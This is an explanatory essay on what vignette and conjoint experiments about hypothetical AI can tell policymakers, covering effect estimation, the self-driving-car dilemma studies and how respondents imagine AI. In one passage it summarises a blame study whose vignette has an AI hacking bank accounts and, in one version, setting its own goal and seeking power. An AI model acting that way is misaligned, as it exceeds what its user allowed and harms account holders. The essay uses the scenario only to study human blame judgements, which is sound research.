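# What vignette experiments about hypothetical AI can and cannot tell policymakers

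## What is a vignette experiment about future AI?

In a vignette experiment, researchers give people a short description of a situation, randomly vary some detail between readers, and compare the readers' judgements. The description, called the vignette, may be a paragraph, a table or a picture. Sociologists and market researchers developed forms of the method in the 1970s, and psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have since adopted it. Over the past decade, many of them have applied it to artificial intelligence that did not exist, or barely existed, at the time of the study, such as driverless cars in unavoidable crashes, machines that may be able to suffer, and systems that pick their own goals. The results reach people who write laws and design products, often as a single percentage.

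### One small study

Suppose researchers want to know whether people blame an AI system less when a person has approved its decision. They could write a vignette about a hospital in 2035 that uses an AI system to schedule operations. One evening the system postpones a patient's operation by a week to make room for a more urgent case, and the patient gets worse while waiting. Half the readers then learn that a nurse approved the change before it took effect, while the other half learn that no staff member saw it. The text is otherwise the same. All readers then rate how much blame the AI system deserves, from 0 to 100.

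A computer randomly assigns 400 people to two groups of 200. The mean rating is 48 among readers of the nurse version and 61 among readers of the version without the nurse, so the estimated effect of removing the nurse is 61 − 48 = 13 points. Chance alone would produce some difference between the groups, so the researchers calculate how large that difference is likely to be. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 28, the standard error of the difference is 28 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.5 to 18.5, well above zero.

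Each reader rates only one version, so researchers cannot observe how the same person would have rated the other. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, experience of hospitals and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. The mean rating in one group therefore estimates what the other group's mean would have been if it had read the same version.

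That guarantee is strong but narrow. Random assignment does not make the participants a random sample, so if all 400 came from a paid online panel, the 13-point difference describes people like them. The difference is also an average, so a third of the readers could have moved by 39 points while the rest did not move at all. Finally, randomisation cannot ensure what methodologists call information equivalence, which means that changing one described feature leaves readers' beliefs about all the other features unchanged. For example, a reader who learns that no member of staff saw the change may conclude that the hospital is short of nurses or badly run, and this may change how much they blame the machine.

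In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American readers a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, a user orders the hacking. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. In the last, the AI sets the goal as well as the means. With just over fifty readers per version, mean blame of the AI was 47.4, 73.7 and 73.2 respectively. Blame was about 26 points higher when the AI chose the means, but no higher still when it also chose the goal. The versions differ in more than the AI's autonomy, because the user who orders a crime is also guiltier than the user who asks for money, and the AI that sets its own goal is also seeking power. Carro and Lagnado suggest that autonomy explains the difference in blame, but no analysis of these ratings can separate its effect from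 those of the other changes.

### Several features at once

In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) address this problem for political science with the conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between or rate options whose attributes all vary randomly and independently. In one of their studies, 311 Americans compared imaginary presidential candidates who differed in age, religion, income and five other attributes. Because these attributes allow 186,624 different candidates, far more than the respondents could see, the researchers estimate the average effect of each attribute rather than compare complete candidates.

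They defined the average marginal component effect (AMCE) for this. It is the change in the chance that respondents choose an option when one of its attributes changes, averaged over the other attributes. For example, respondents might see pairs of robots that dispense medicine and choose which one a regulator should allow. The robots differ in where they work and whether a nurse confirms each dose. The figures below are invented, and each gives the share of contests that a robot of that kind won against a randomly generated rival.

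| Where the robot works | Nurse confirms each dose | Nobody confirms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 62% | 48% | 14 points |
| Private home | 58% | 32% | 26 points |

In symbols, with b standing for the place and p(b) for the weight it receives:

AMCE = Σ p(b) × [P(chosen with nurse, b) − P(chosen without nurse, b)]

If hospitals and homes appear equally often, this comes to 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 26 = 20 points. The pooled figures also give 20 points, since robots with a nurse won 60% of their contests and robots without one won 40%. Hainmueller and colleagues proved that when the attributes vary independently, this difference in means estimates the AMCE without bias, however respondents choose.

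The choice of weights can change the AMCE even when respondents' answers stay the same, though. If the analyst expects four in five such robots to work in private homes and weights the rows to match, leaving the rivals as they were, the AMCE becomes 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 26 = 23.6 points. An analyst could take the weights from real products if the technology were already on the market, but future technology has no such products. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend equal weights by default and ask researchers to state and justify whatever weights they use.

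In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024), 1,163 Americans saw pairs of "artificial beings" that might exist now or in the future and chose which of the two it would be more morally wrong to harm. Describing a being as somewhat autonomous, rather than not at all, raised its chance of being chosen by 6.2 percentage points. Describing it as expressing emotions to a great extent raised that chance by 22.1 points. These figures compare the effects of different features. They do not measure how many people think it wrong to harm a machine, because even respondents who think it is never wrong had to pick one of the two.

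An AMCE can favour a feature that most respondents don't want, as *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed. Suppose five respondents choose among the four robots in the table, with every pairing equally likely and a coin toss when the two robots are identical. Three of them would rather do without the nurse, but they care most about where the robot works and consider the nurse only when both robots work in the same place. The other two want the nurse and consider that first. Adding a nurse lowers a robot's chance of being chosen by 25 points for each of the three and raises it by 50 for each of the two. The average is (2 × 50 − 3 × 25) / 5 = +5 points, so the AMCE favours the nurse even though three of the five respondents don't want one.

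Researchers agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what it should be used to measure. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the AMCE as the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected share of the vote. That interpretation is correct in the robot example, where a nurse raises a robot's expected share of choices from 47.5% to 52.5%. Someone designing a product or a campaign may need that number, but it doesn't show what most people prefer.

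### Philosophers, survey researchers and pollsters

Vignette studies go by several names, which differ more in purpose than in technique. Experimental philosophy uses empirical methods for philosophical ends. According to Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, its most common tool is a questionnaire about a short story modelled on a philosopher's thought experiment. They describe a study in which Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe gave 41 people an account of a universe where earlier events fix everything that happens. When asked in general terms whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no. Other readers were told about a particular man in that universe who murders his family, and only 28% denied that he was fully responsible. The sample was too small to estimate what a nation thinks about free will, but the study did not aim to do that. Philosophers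 had assumed that ordinary people find determinism and responsibility incompatible, and the study showed that people's answers depend on how the question is asked.

Psychologists and political scientists use the same method to explain attitudes and behaviour, and they usually call it a survey experiment. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a recent one on AI policy. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed pairs of imaginary regulations to 14,239 adults in seven countries. Each regulation aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each respondent saw nine pairs, choosing one regulation from each pair and rating both.

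In a plain opinion poll, everyone gets the same question, and the pollster tries to find respondents who resemble the population. Lundgren and Tallberg also included a question like this, asking everyone how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Their survey also compares countries, but this comparison isn't a true experiment because researchers can't assign people to countries. When respondents in India show a weaker preference for safety than respondents in Britain, the cause could be any difference between the two samples.

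### Why ask before the technology exists

The usual justification comes from what David Collingridge in 1980 called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One reason for the delay, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and some of them acquire an interest in keeping it.

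Running experiments on people's reactions early could provide some of the missing knowledge in time. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) make this case in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, citing among other work their own Moral Machine, an online experiment on driverless-car crashes. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) likewise value vignettes for letting researchers study plausible systems before wide deployment.

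Vignette experiments are only a partial fit for Collingridge's problem. He worried about not knowing how a technology will affect society, but in a vignette the researcher writes those effects. Respondents then judge the consequences as described. If the description is wrong, measuring their reaction precisely does not help much. Collingridge put less trust in foresight than in keeping mistakes easy to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, his recommendations included keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate error.

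### Four kinds of claim

A policymaker can take four different things from a study like Lundgren and Tallberg's, and each needs something that good randomisation does not provide.

A share claim is about how many people hold a view, such as "60% oppose this". Lundgren and Tallberg make a similar claim when they write that citizens in all seven countries strongly support regulating AI, though they base it on average ratings, not a head count. Random assignment doesn't make such claims more accurate. They require a sample that resembles the population in the respects that matter, a question that people understand in much the same way, and opinions that people held before they were asked. Lundgren and Tallberg's sample matched national figures on age, gender and education, but that may not cover interest in technology. Conjoint results are easy to mistake for shares. In their study, proposals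 aimed at safety were chosen 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, but that gap includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. Where the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time. That is a share of choices, and the share of people who prefer safety may differ.

The 12-point difference is an effect claim, meaning a claim that changing one feature of the described case shifts judgements by a certain amount. Randomisation provides most of the support for such a claim, but information equivalence remains a problem because a respondent may suppose that a safety rule is also stricter or costlier. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to limit this by starting each block of questions by describing the benefits and risks of AI at similar length. An effect claim must also hold beyond the people and wording that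 produced it. In China, the safety effect was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

Forecast claims are about what people will think or do once the technology exists. Lundgren and Tallberg make one when they judge that rules built around safety, government authority and international coordination are "more likely to prove politically sustainable". Their evidence is stated preference, which is what people say they would choose or support, rather than revealed preference, which is what their actual choices show. Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the gap between answers with nothing at stake and choices that have consequences. In a study by Chow and colleagues, 248 office workers reported less intention to ask colleagues for help after imagining work done with AI. Finding out whether such workers do ask less would require observing them. EGAP's *10 Things to Know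 About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of social scientists, warns that survey findings may not carry over to the real world. Future AI adds a difficulty because the conditions being forecast do not exist yet. A forecast therefore needs prospective validity, which means the result must still hold once the technology exists. Lundgren and Tallberg themselves expect preferences to shift as people encounter the effects of AI.

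The last type of claim is normative, about what a law, company or machine ought to do. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that governments wishing to secure durable public support may need to give safety more weight. Their result gives no guidance to a government with some other aim. Carro and Lagnado call their approach descriptive, not normative, but hope it can inform liability rules. Deriving such a rule from their blame ratings requires a further premise, for instance that courts should follow common sense about who caused a harm. A lawyer who thinks liability should fall on whoever could most cheaply have prevented the harm can accept all the study's results and still reject the rule.

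## What did the self-driving-car dilemmas show?

Driverless cars in unavoidable crashes are the best-known subject of vignette experiments about AI. The first large studies date from 2015, when no such cars were on sale. Since then, several teams have posed much the same dilemmas in different formats, so policymakers can check which answers depend on how researchers ask.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

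For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) surveyed 1,928 Americans in six online studies between June and November 2015. They recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Respondents read about a driverless car heading for people on the road. In the main scenario, the car could either hit them or swerve and kill its own passenger. Each survey ended with an easy question about the scene, such as the number of pedestrians, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong.

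In the first study, 76% of 182 respondents said it would be more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how cars should be programmed on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. The second study varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose to about the first study's level as the number of pedestrians grew.

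The third study added a question about buying. Respondents imagined riding in the car, in some versions with a family member, and still rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint for morality. But on a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth study, respondents divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The program that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for use in a car they might buy.

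Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each is tempted to ride in one that doesn't. Governments often solve such problems through regulation, so the researchers asked about it in the last two studies. Respondents tended to oppose a legal requirement, even when the sacrifice would save ten people. The median likelihood they gave of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

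The researchers argued from this that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose, using invented figures, that driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a rule that makes them minimise casualties would prevent another 10. If the rule puts buyers off and delays the cars by a year, 1,000 more people die, and the rule would take a century to save as many. But the argument depends on the delay, and the only evidence for it is how people rated a product they had never seen. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves warned that the gap reflected opinion "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and might not last.

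The contrast between citizen and buyer is better supported than the forecast. The same people praised a car but were reluctant to buy it, whether they gave ratings or points. The gap between 59 and 21 is harder to interpret. Respondents may have pictured an unregulated car that protects them, since a manufacturer could program it in any way, or they may just dislike government rules about what they can buy. A median rating of 59 also does not mean that 59% of people would buy the car.

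### Forty million decisions

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger team that wanted to vary nine features of a crash at once and compare countries, which required more respondents than an ordinary survey could supply. So Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, used a website that people would visit for fun and share with friends. It opened in June 2016 and by December 2017 had collected 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories.

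Each visitor saw pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. One group would die if the car stayed on course, and another would die if it swerved. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. They could not choose to toss a coin or to ignore who the victims were. After 13 dilemmas, they saw a summary of their choices beside the average of other users.

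The software built each dilemma from a set of 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas tested six contrasts, twice each: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, higher or lower status, fit or overweight, and women or men. For an age dilemma, the software chose a group size from one to five and matched each younger character with an older one of the same sex, such as a girl with an elderly woman. It also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, this allowed 1,421,927 combinations of characters, with 18 versions of each, or about 26 million dilemmas. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random.

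The team then calculated an AMCE for each feature, meaning here its average effect on a group's chance of being spared. From strongest to weakest, visitors preferred to spare:

1. humans over pets
2. more lives over fewer
3. the young over the old
4. people crossing legally over jaywalkers
5. people of higher status over people of lower status
6. the fit over the overweight
7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers
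9. whoever would live if the car stayed on course

The age effect was 0.49. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so visitors must have spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The preference for staying on course was 0.06, a split of 53 to 47.

These sizes depend partly on the pairings the designers allowed. At first, the site never asked visitors to choose between two groups of women or two groups of children. The team later added a few such pairings but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expected that counting these pairings equally would halve five of the effects, including age, but leave the effect of the number of lives the same. The age effect would then be about 0.25, with no change in visitors' preferences.

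The team also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Visitors spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than the adult and a cat 16 points less often. They spared criminals less often than dogs, but probably few of them wanted cars to look up the criminal records of people on a crossing.

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their nine effects, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where visitors also favoured women and fit people more strongly and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Visitors from richer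 countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality distinguished more between an executive and a homeless person.

However, visitors to the Moral Machine website were a self-selected sample. Only about a quarter gave their demographic details. Of those, 27% were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The standard error of 0.0008 on the age effect rules out chance as an explanation but not selection bias, because adding more of the same kind of people doesn't make a sample more representative. When the team reweighted its American respondents to match census figures on age, sex, income and education, the strongest effects barely changed, and only the preference for pedestrians over passengers was clearly affected. Reweighting works only if, for example, 60-year-old women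 who use the site think like 60-year-old women who don't, and the team acknowledged that this might be false. There was no such check for most other countries, so some of the differences between countries may be due to differences in who found the website.

The dilemmas also assumed unrealistic certainty. Everyone in the car's path would die, and the car always correctly identified who was a child and who was a doctor. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) ran four experiments in which the people involved faced a risk of injury. Most participants still chose to save five pedestrians over the driver, but the perceived level of risk affected their choices.

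Awad and colleagues said that policymakers should not treat their data as the final word on what societies prefer. But they also warned that governments that forbid cars to distinguish between people by age would face a strong backlash when a car sacrificed children. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had taken that position in 2017 on age and other personal features. Their forecast assumes that people who spare the child in a picture also want cars programmed to do so.

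### What happens when people can choose equality

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) challenged that assumption. Someone who thinks cars should ignore sex has no way to say so on the Moral Machine. They have to choose whether the car kills the man or the woman, and the analysis counts that choice as a preference.

For their first study, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, with quotas meant to match each population on age, gender and ethnicity. After attention checks, 2,352 remained. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two formats, each with eight questions about how to program driverless cars, one for each Moral Machine feature except species. On the age question, the "forced inequality" format let respondents say that cars should kill elderly people to save children, or kill children to save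 elderly people. The "equality allowed" format added a third answer, treating the lives of children and elderly people equally.

When people had to choose which group to save, their answers followed the Moral Machine's pattern, even though the sample was different and the questions were much simpler. For instance, 87.7% chose to save women over men. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. It was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

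Both sets of answers can be sincere. A person may think that sex should not affect whom a car saves and still lean slightly towards saving the woman when forced to choose. The forced format records which way people lean but not how strongly, so a firm conviction and a tie-break produce the same answer.

Bigman and Gray recognized that people might like the third answer simply because it doesn't mention killing. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Still, 92.6% chose it for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. The result changed for jaywalking, where 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

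In their third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One took account only of the situation, such as how many people it would kill and whether it had to swerve. The other also took account of age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. This result can't settle the argument about age, because the second car combined age with gender and status. A respondent who wanted cars to spare children but was appalled by the idea of sparing executives would have had to reject it.

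*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), by the Moral Machine team, made three points, one of them about wording. In Bigman and Gray's first study, two answers contained the word "kill" and the third, the equality answer, did not. An equally accurate version of the third would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Awad and colleagues noted that less favourable wording in the second study had already reduced the share choosing the equality answer by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. (The printed version says "by 16 percentage points to 27%", apparently an editing slip.) For gender, the drop was only about 5 points. The first study used British and American samples with demographic quotas, and the second used Americans from Mechanical Turk, so the drop could partly reflect who was answering.

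Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors could have expressed indifference through their choices. Someone who thought age irrelevant could have decided every case on other grounds, such as always letting the car go straight. If millions of people had done this, the age effect would have been close to zero. This argument is correct and shows that visitors responded to age, but it doesn't show that they regarded each click as a vote for a rule. Bigman and Gray had asked readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

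The third point rested on new data. After their 13 dilemmas, some visitors had gone on to set a slider for each of the nine features. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, with equal weight in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most leaned clearly towards saving humans, more lives, younger people and those crossing legally. For sex, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers and staying on course, the most common position was the middle. These four preferences had also been weak in the dilemmas. The sliders and dilemmas clearly differed only on status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal weight. Awad and colleagues accepted that the dilemmas had probably picked up a bias that visitors would not want cars to act on.

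The sliders are good evidence that the forced format didn't create the preference for the young by itself. But they are not an independent check, because each slider started at a position the site had estimated from the visitor's own choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. A second analysis, which counted only the sliders that people had moved, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The respondents were also self-selected visitors to the Moral Machine who had just answered 13 dilemmas about whom to kill.

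The two teams therefore disagree less than the exchange suggests. In both teams' data, most people choose to treat the sexes equally, and rich and poor equally, when they have that option. Their main disagreement is about age. Neither team ran the obvious test, which would be to randomly assign people from a single sample to see one of three wordings ("treat equally", "without considering age" or "indiscriminately kill") and compare the answers.

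### Where respondents sit and how long they think

Besides adding a third answer, researchers can change the format by putting the person answering in a different position. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) did this in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, keeping the two outcomes and the Moral Machine's style of picture. They ran six online studies, mainly or wholly with Americans, and one in a Danish laboratory.

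In the first study, a car had to kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian on a crossing. The researchers asked some people to imagine being the passenger, some the pedestrian and some an observer. Half had five seconds to answer and the others had thirty. People who imagined being the pedestrian sacrificed the pedestrian 22.8% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who imagined being the passenger. The time limit made a bigger difference. Of the people given five seconds, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given thirty.

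In the online studies of time pressure, Frank and colleagues removed hurried respondents who took more than seven seconds and unhurried ones who took less, so the two groups were no longer alike on average. These exclusions removed a quarter of the sample in the first study. If people who naturally decide quickly are also more protective of pedestrians, the hurried group could appear more protective even if hurrying changed nobody's mind. The Danish study avoided this problem by keeping all 128 participants, each of whom made 84 decisions. Among those answering as observers, the hurried group sacrificed pedestrians 38.8% of the time and the unhurried group 49.6%. This difference is in the same direction as the online result, but a comparison between two groups drawn from 128 people can't be very precise.

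Perspective mattered more in Denmark. When participants had plenty of time, they chose to sacrifice pedestrians 43.1% of the time if they imagined being a pedestrian and 57.9% if they imagined being the passenger. This fits the gap that Bonnefon and colleagues found between people's views as citizens and as buyers. It also makes it unclear whose view a survey of onlookers measures. In the online studies, Frank and colleagues found that observers answered almost like passengers, perhaps because most were regular car users.

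One of their results seems to conflict with the earlier work. In the first study, most people preferred to kill the passenger to save one other person, whatever the perspective or time limit. Bonnefon and colleagues had found that only 23% approved of that choice. Both teams used paid American respondents, but they differed in pictures, wording and how they asked the question, and no study has separated the effects of these differences. A policymaker who had read only one of the two papers would have been confident about the majority view, but might have been wrong.

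The effect of age also varied between studies. In one online study with two passengers and one pedestrian, replacing an adult passenger with a child made no detectable difference to whom people saved. In the Danish laboratory, a child in the car raised the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by half. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Each online respondent made one decision, while the Danish participants faced dozens of dilemmas, some with children and some without. Seeing age vary repeatedly may suggest to people that it ought to count, and visitors to the Moral Machine also saw it vary in this way. But the online and Danish studies also differed in country and setting, so repetition is only a possible explanation.

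Small details of the drawings had large effects. Moving the passenger from the front left seat to the back more than doubled the odds that people would save the passenger and sacrifice the pedestrian, even though the cars had no steering wheel and the instructions said that they drove themselves. Frank and colleagues suspect that people held whoever sat in the "driver's" seat partly responsible. In another study, people were less likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed at a red light than one who used the crossing properly, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers later realised that people might have taken the red light to be the car's. For the Danish study, they drew separate lights for the car and the pedestrians, and jaywalking then multiplied the odds of being sacrificed by 3.6.

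### Which results survive a change of format

The table sets the Moral Machine's forced choices beside the most common answers in the two formats that allowed equality.

| Feature | Forced choice on the website | Bigman and Gray, equality allowed | Sliders, Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Humans | Not asked | Humans |
| More or fewer lives | More | More | More |
| Young or old | Young | Equal | Young |
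| Crossing legally or not | Legally | Equal in Study 1, legally in Study 2 | Legally |
| Higher or lower status | Higher | Equal | Equal |
| Fit or overweight | Fit | Equal | Equal |
| Women or men | Women | Equal | Equal |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians, weakly | Equal | Equal |
| Stay or swerve | Stay, weakly | Equal | Equal |

The preference for saving more lives is the most consistent result. It appeared in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues and in every column of the table, and in Denmark it held under time pressure and from all three perspectives. The preference for saving humans over pets held in both tests of it. A regulator could reasonably assume that most respondents hold both preferences, at least in the countries where researchers have used careful samples.

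When people must pick a victim, sex, status and fitness affect whom they pick, but these preferences don't reflect how people think cars should be programmed. For example, it would be wrong to report that "most people want cars to save women first", because nearly everyone rejects that policy when given the option. The results for age and jaywalking are less clear because they change with the wording and the sample. When the choice is between one passenger and one pedestrian, there is no stable majority for saving either.

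Some researchers have changed their methods in response to criticism of forced choice. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), for example, let groups discussing a driverless-car dilemma choose a rule that treats all lives equally. But other researchers still use the original figures as a record of what humanity prefers. One experiment in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treated each of 137 countries as a single voter, with moral weights estimated from the forced choices of the Moral Machine's visitors from that country. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a language model's agreement with people by the distance between its nine effects and the Moral Machine's. A model scores lower on that measure if it gives no weight to whether a victim is a man or a woman, although 97.9% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to treat men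 and women equally when they had that option.

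## What do respondents imagine when they read about a future AI?

In one of the driverless-car studies, Frank and colleagues drew a red light for the pedestrian, which respondents may have mistaken for the car's. Such misreadings are hard to avoid because a hundred-word vignette leaves most of the situation open. It may omit who built the machine, who can switch it off or whether earlier models failed. Readers fill in these details from films, news and the products they know. The resulting picture, including the details they added, is their construal of the situation.

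### What comes to mind

*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults which technology they first think of when they think of AI. In the full results, chatbots came first with 29% (Pew Research Center, 2026). Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and 7% named images and videos. When YouGov gave Americans a list of ten technologies, "robotic automation systems" came first with 20%, ahead of text generators with 13%. A list reminds people of things they wouldn't have thought of themselves, and some of that 20% may have pictured a factory arm rather than a film robot.

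People also differ in what they think AI is. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected thousands of metaphors from the public. About 10% compared AI to a brain, 8% to a robot and 5% to a library, while others compared it to a growing child. Someone who thinks of AI as a library will probably react differently to a story about deleting an AI system than someone who thinks of it as a child.

Differences in what respondents imagine do little harm to a claim about an effect if readers of both versions of a vignette imagine the same mixture of machines. The difference between the groups is then an average effect across chatbots, robots and whatever else people had in mind. These differences are a bigger problem for claims about the share of people who hold a view. Suppose 60% of respondents oppose letting "an AI system" run a hospital ward. Some of them have rejected a chatbot and others a robot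 nurse, and the figure doesn't show how many oppose each.

Forecasts based on vignettes have a further problem, because the mix of machines that respondents imagine changes over time. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, although the latest survey left out the short definition of AI that opened the earlier ones. Hardly anyone who answered a vignette about "an intelligent machine" in 2015 could have pictured today's chatbots. If the same text gets different answers now, people's values may have stayed the same while the machine they imagine has changed.

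### One word and ten beliefs

Researchers can't safely attribute an effect to the detail they vary if changing it also changes what respondents imagine about the rest of the scenario. Information equivalence means that the rest stays the same. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) defined this condition formally in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* and tested it, mainly by repeating an experiment on why democracies rarely fight each other.

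The researchers told 3,080 Americans about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, and all then said whether they would support using military force against it. The researchers also asked about ten other features of the country, such as its region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. They asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, to discourage respondents from treating these features as results of its form of government.

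In the basic version of the story, the word "democracy" shifted beliefs about all ten. Readers of the democratic version were more likely to picture a rich, white, Christian country that was already an American ally. If they were then less willing to attack it, the reason may have been that it was a democracy, that they thought it was an ally, or that it resembled their own country.

Dafoe and colleagues explain this as sensible reasoning. Democracies are richer on average and more often European, so a reader who learns that a country is a democracy has good reason to revise their guesses about its other features. Researchers can therefore predict which beliefs will shift by looking at which features go together in the real world.

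That advice is hard to follow for future AI. Researchers can't check whether machines with feelings also tend to be autonomous, dangerous or expensive, because there is no population of such machines to study. Readers still expect certain features to go together, but they learned those expectations from fiction and a few years of chatbots. Researchers therefore have less evidence for predicting which beliefs a word will shift.

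### How much of an effect belongs to the named feature

In the simplest case, each belief adds its own amount to the judgement. Then:

measured effect = β + Σ δₖ × γₖ

Here β is the effect of the named feature itself. For every other feature k, δₖ is how much the wording shifts respondents' belief about that feature, and γₖ is the feature's effect on the judgement. The sum is zero if the wording shifts no other beliefs, or shifts only beliefs that don't affect the judgement.

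Suppose a vignette describes a farmer who plans to scrap a harvesting machine and erase its memory. One group reads about "a harvesting machine" and the other about "an autonomous harvesting machine". In this invented example, the first group rates the wrongness of the plan at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the second rates it at 34, so the measured effect of "autonomous" is 14 points. But the word also changes what readers believe about the machine. With it, 45% believe the machine can feel, up from 20%, and 30% believe it is dangerous, up from 10%. Believing that the machine can feel adds 40 points to a reader's rating, and believing that it is dangerous subtracts 15.

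| Belief about the machine | Shift caused by "autonomous" | Effect of the belief | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can feel | +0.25 | +40 | +10 |
| It is dangerous | +0.20 | −15 | −3 |
| It runs itself (the named feature) | | | +7 |
| Measured effect | | | +14 |

Only half of the measured effect comes from autonomy. The measured effect can even have the opposite sign from autonomy's own effect. If autonomy had lowered the rating by 2 points, the experiment would still have shown a rise of 5, because other factors raised it by 7.

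Whether the extra 7 points are a mistake depends on the question. *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey 2015), an earlier draft of the same work, distinguishes the effect of describing something in a certain way from the effect of the thing itself. A manufacturer who wants to know how the public will react to the word "autonomous" in an advertisement needs the 14-point figure, because customers will draw the same conclusions as the respondents. A legislator who wants to know whether people think autonomy alone justifies protecting a machine needs the 7-point figure. That figure is also the better forecast if autonomous harvesters go on sale and everyone learns that they are harmless and feel nothing.

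Researchers observe the 14 and, if they ask, the two shifts in belief, but they can't get the 7 directly from these data. To learn how believing that the AI has feelings affects the judgement, they would need another experiment that varies whether the AI is described as having feelings, and that wording could shift other beliefs too.

### Autonomy and the capacity to feel

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. In pilot studies with 374 Americans, participants listed free will as a core capacity of both, so the two ideas already overlapped in their minds.

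The 2,702 participants in the four main experiments read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information. In Experiment 1, half of the 254 participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time, act independently and change its own goals. The other half read that it could do none of this. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and ordered it to work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

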